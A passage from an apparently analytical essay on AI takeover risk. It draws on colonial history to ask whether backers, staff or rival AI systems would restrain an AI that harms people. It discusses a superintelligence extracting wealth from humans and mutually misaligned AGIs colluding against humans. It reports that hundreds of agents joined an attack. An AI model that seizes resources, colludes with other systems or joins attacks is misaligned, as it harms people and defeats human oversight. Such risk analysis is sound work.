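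Thompson (2025), an economist, models a superintelligence that wants to take as much as it can. He finds that under "surprisingly weak conditions" it does not take everything. If people can flee to a rival system, each system has to treat them well enough to keep them. If only one system exists, it still gains from leaving people able to produce. Suppose people own goods worth 300 and produce another 100 each year. A system that seizes everything and leaves them unable to work gets 300 once, while one that takes 40 a year has collected more by the eighth year.

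This resembles an argument that had some influence in 1904, when Bülow stopped the shooting of the Herero partly because the colony needed their labour. The survivors were then put in forced labour camps, so a ruler's interest in people's output can keep them alive but leave them unfree. The argument also fails if Kokotajlo is right that whoever controls the AI systems will not need humans, because people would then produce nothing worth taxing.

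People also may not be able to count on one AI system to side with them and expose its rivals. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that systems with different goals could still cooperate and leave humans out. The paper compares them to two criminals who know each other so well that, questioned separately, they give the same alibi without having agreed on one. Sufficiently advanced systems might predict each other just as well, while humans could neither predict them nor take part in the bargain. Humans could offer one system a better deal, but it would have to believe that they could deliver.

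There is little evidence about how AI systems respond to each other's misconduct. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an attack. The agents all came from one developer, so the case can't show how systems with different aims would behave, or whether the rest objected or were occupied with other tasks.

### How far the cases weaken the hope

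The colonial cases most weaken the hope that an AI system's human backers would object to its violence when those backers are safe and comfortable. Users who like the system, shareholders who profit from it and voters who believe it protects them would be in roughly the same position as the home publics that endorsed colonial wars. There is little reason to expect them to behave better just because the violence comes from software.

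The colonial cases are a poor guide to what people will want if they see an AI system as a danger to themselves, but they are more useful for seeing how those people's opposition could fail. Opponents of the German war won more votes than its supporters in 1907 but still lost the Reichstag, and critics of the South African camps got reforms only after thousands had died. American majorities who want AI to slow down could likewise be right and have little effect.

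Staff have a somewhat better record than the public. Officials close to the decision, not voters, had Trotha's order withdrawn. They acted from mixed motives and too late for most of the Herero who had fled into the desert, but their intervention is a precedent for insiders with early knowledge doing what the public did not. That precedent is relevant to AI companies because they still depend on their staff.

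The colonial cases give almost no reason to expect that other AI systems would defend humans against an AI system that harmed them. Large numbers of British and German voters backed the wars even though they belonged to the same species as the victims, heard Christian sermons about mercy and could read their soldiers' letters in the newspaper. An AI system might do better if its developers had trained it to care about people, but a system that would defend humans against other AI systems is already at least partly aligned, so developers would first have to solve much of the alignment problem.
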